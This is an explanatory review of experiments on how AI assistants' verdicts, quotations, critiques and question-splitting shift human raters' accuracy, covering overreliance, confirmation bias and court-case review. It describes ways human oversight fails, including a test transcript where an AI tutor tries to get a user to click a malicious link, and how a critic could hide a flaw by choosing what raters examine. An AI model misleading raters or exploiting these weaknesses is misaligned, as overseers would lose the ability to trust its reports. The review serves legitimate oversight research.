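What an assistant shows raters can determine whether its errors mislead them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked raters whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Their assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Eight groups of raters saw different parts of this output, a ninth saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, and a tenth worked unaided. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

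| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the assistant was right | Raters' accuracy when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher than unaided | About 53% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 43% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | About 46% |
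| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

(The approximate figures follow from the regression coefficients that Jain and colleagues published.)

The assistant's reasoning and verdicts made raters about 15 points more accurate when it was right and about 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. It was right on about three fifths of these sentences, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The assistance changed many of the raters' answers but hardly changed their average accuracy over all the sentences.

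Quotations without a verdict helped when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may still have been useful when the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them. A critic could similarly quote the relevant passage of a contract or a library's documentation and let the rater decide whether the answer conflicts with it.

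The evidence for showing raters only quotations is promising but not settled. Quotations raised overall accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023), but Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of assistance, so the chance that at least one useless form would look at least this good is up to about 20%. In a later round, when raters were more practised, quotations no longer improved their accuracy. In that round, showing raters the full output with confidence made them less accurate than working alone. A bonus for accuracy did not stop raters from following wrong verdicts that came with reasoning.

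These figures also combine two kinds of wrong verdict. The assistant sometimes accepted a false sentence, which is like a miss, and sometimes rejected a true one, which is like a false alarm. Raters may follow one kind more readily than the other.

### Adopting a wrong suggestion

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of questions, including reading comprehension, graduate-level science and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving its user. On the 122 test questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident, raters saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

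Raters adopted the model's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% when it was wrong, so they evidently had some ability to tell the difference, but not much. Their accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on questions that the model had answered correctly, and from 19.3% to 24.6% on the others, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but the 61.0% overstates how many raters the model misled. Unaided raters had already got more than 80% of those questions wrong, and some who adopted a wrong suggestion would have given the same answer without it. Jain and colleagues used a stricter test, which measures whether raters do worse with a wrong assistant than they would alone. By that test, these suggestions did no harm on average.

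The suggestions may still have done harm on particular questions. In the full set of 191 low-confidence questions, the researchers found 15 where neither suggestion was right and most raters answered correctly only if they had seen no suggestions. Some of these were tedious problems that a careful person could solve, such as deeply nested logical expressions, where raters could accept a suggestion instead of doing the work. Each majority came from only a few people, so chance would produce some of these reversals. But when a long answer is tedious to check, raters could similarly take a critic's silence as a reason not to check it.

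### When research makes a rater more confident in a wrong answer

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) examined whether raters correct a wrong assistant when they have more time and can look things up. It gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. For each question, the freelancers estimated how likely each of two answers was, read GPT-4's answer and reasons, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

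GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so someone who always agreed with it would have scored 75%. After hours of checking, the freelancers did no better, scoring 74% without the list of research questions and 73% with it. Experts judged only about 40% of the research questions likely to help a non-expert, which may be why the list did not help.

The freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of those who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A person who confirms several true statements in a wrong answer may come to trust its conclusion. The pattern would also appear if the available sources misled non-experts. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need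 to know how often people who had not seen GPT-4's answer reached the same wrong conclusions.

A comparison group of ten people researched the questions with no AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers who had seen GPT-4's answers. But two others scored 50% and 58%, and the group is too small and its scores too varied to show that the AI held people back.

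In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported the more hopeful result that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that people may have done well by answering themselves when they knew the answer and deferring to the model otherwise.

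Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a person knows the answers to 20, including 10 that the model gets wrong. The person can score 80 by deferring to the model on the other 80 questions, without judging any of its arguments. If a later model gets 90 right and misses only 2 of the person's 20, the same strategy scores only 2 points higher than the model alone. Such gains are weak evidence that people can catch errors in subjects they do not know.

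The reanalysis does not prove that people used this strategy. They may have talked longest about the questions they found hardest, in which case the longer conversations did not cause the lower accuracy. But the reanalysis does mean that a pair's total score is poor evidence of careful checking.

### Assistance with citations in court cases

A more encouraging result comes from a task closer to a critic's. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, a court can grant the other side a default judgment after checking that the claim meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that checks debt-collection cases against seven such requirements, including that the plaintiff has documented every sale of the debt. For each, it gives a recommendation and cites the relevant quotations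 or tables in the case files.

In a controlled experiment with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. On the requirements that took the most searching, the assistant reduced errors by up to 62%. Correct recommendations therefore helped enough to outweigh any harm from wrong ones, even though the students saw the assistant's verdicts.

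The result is compatible with the losses Jain and colleagues found. They deliberately selected sentences on which their assistant was often wrong, whereas the law students reviewed ordinary cases. The students could also check a recommendation against a highlighted passage in files averaging about 55 pages. A rater who doubts a claim about the wider world has no such limited set of documents to search.

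The assistant's format also requires it to address all seven requirements, so if it overlooks a missing record of sale, the reviewer sees a specific claim that the requirement is satisfied and can look for the evidence. An ordinary critic that overlooked the record would not mention it. The format helps only with flaws that someone has put on the checklist, and court staff may have less time to use it than the students did. Worledge and colleagues estimate that attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend an average of four minutes on each case. They also found that 4% of 188 default judgments the court had granted had defects that should have prevented the judgment altogether.

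### Opposing arguments, smaller tasks and looking first

Researchers have tried to make raters less dependent on one verdict by showing them the case for both sides. In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question a chatbot that was right 75% of the time. Half first read its arguments for each of the two possible answers. This group moved less towards the chatbot's preferred answer and did better when it was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. Jain and colleagues also showed raters opposing arguments, but these made no clear difference in either case, perhaps because they doubled the amount of text and raters ignored them.

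Splitting questions into parts had very uneven results. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break each question into smaller ones, pass those it was unsure of to a rater, and combine the answers. Overall accuracy was 26.3%, against 28.4% for unaided raters. The method helped on questions that required several separate facts, which a rater could look up one by one. It helped more on reading comprehension, but human checking did not produce that gain, because the model passed almost none of the smaller questions to raters.

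On all 17 questions about possible deception, splitting the task led to the wrong answer. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the transcript into ten questions about topics such as weeds and ground cover, none of which addressed whether the tutor's behaviour was suspicious. A critic that selects the parts of an answer for a rater to examine could hide a flaw in the same way.

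The remaining approach is to have raters judge the work before they see the AI's output. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that making an initial decision can reduce overreliance. However, participants in both experiments by Recchia and colleagues also answered first and still moved towards the AI's wrong answers. Their first answers were quick judgments on unfamiliar subjects, and in the chatbot experiment these were only slightly better than guessing. The experts in the EduPanel experiment watched and scored each video before seeing the judge's scores, and they seldom changed their minds afterwards. But they all worked in this order, so the experiment does not show that the order made the difference.

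A quick first impression would probably catch few of the flaws that a critic misses. The rater would have to search the answer properly and write down the flaws before opening the critique. In the example with 100 flaws, this could reduce the number that the pair misses from 24 to 12, but it requires a full unaided review. A developer who cannot do that for every answer could require it for a random sample, and use the raters' own lists to estimate how many flaws they stop finding when they see the critique first.
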